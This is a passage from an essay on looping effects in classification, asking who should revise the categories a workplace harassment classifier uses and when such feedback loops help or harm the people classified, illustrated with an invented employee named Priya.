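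A court, a president and a commission all influenced the guidance, while employees had no formal chance to comment on its withdrawal. A company that had copied the guidance into a classifier's policy could have stopped flagging some messages on the day of the withdrawal, even though the law hadn't changed. Boyle advises employers to keep enforcing strong anti-harassment policies.

Neither companies, courts, experts nor the people classified should revise a category alone. A company has the messages and can act quickly, but it may prefer a definition that produces few cases. Courts give reasons and can overrule a company, but only after somebody sues. Experts can study which conduct does lasting damage, but the psychiatrists Hacking described also helped to produce the symptoms they studied. The people classified often know things the others miss. Priya, for example, knows how exclusion has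 affected her work, but the people classified also include the colleagues who shut her out.

Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* argues that people should be able to inspect how AI systems classify them, change the categories, and rely on those changes to last. It objects that users' corrections to the interests Twitter assigns them don't last. This demand is sensible for interests but goes too far for harassment. Someone flagged for harassment should be able to see which messages led to the flag and contest it before a human, but not to delete it.

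Outside groups can also help correct a classifier. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a tool for monitoring the messaging service Telegram in which corrections from civil society organisations build up a dataset for testing and improving the model. It notes that retraining is technically demanding for groups with few resources. In the invented company, a staff committee could similarly correct flags and propose changes to the definition. The law would set a minimum that neither the committee nor the management could lower.

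### When a loop does good or harm

A category that changes along with the people it classifies may be working as it should. According to *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, people can more easily point out a problem as "sexual harassment" once the term is commonly used for less severe acts and for acts on the street as well as at work. Adults benefited similarly when they could at last talk about childhood abuse. A looping effect is beneficial if a new word helps people complain and their complaints lead to better conduct and a better definition.

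*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common views of the growing attention to harm. One is that societies are extending their care to people whose suffering they used to ignore. The other is that societies are becoming over-sensitive and teaching people to see themselves as victims. More reports of harm would fit either view, so deciding between them in a particular case would require knowing whether the people who took up the new description were better or worse off for it.

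*Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* sets out a hypothesis that broader ideas of mental disorder can leave people worse off, though they may also help doctors find cases and reduce stigma. On this hypothesis, high figures for mental disorder prompt awareness campaigns, which encourage more people to interpret their troubles as illness, which raises the figures again. Seeing a misfortune as a symptom can also make it more distressing.

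A description can also trap people who reject it, like the chatbot users whose protests others took as proof of dependency. Whether it traps them depends largely on whether they can refuse it without losing the help that comes with it. Under the company's new definition, Priya can say what her team did to her, and HR puts a stop to it. But her file now lists her as a target of harassment, and new managers who read it are careful around her and hesitate to put her on difficult projects. Priya sees what happened as a dispute that she won. The company could keep the new definition and still let her remove her name from the record that managers see.
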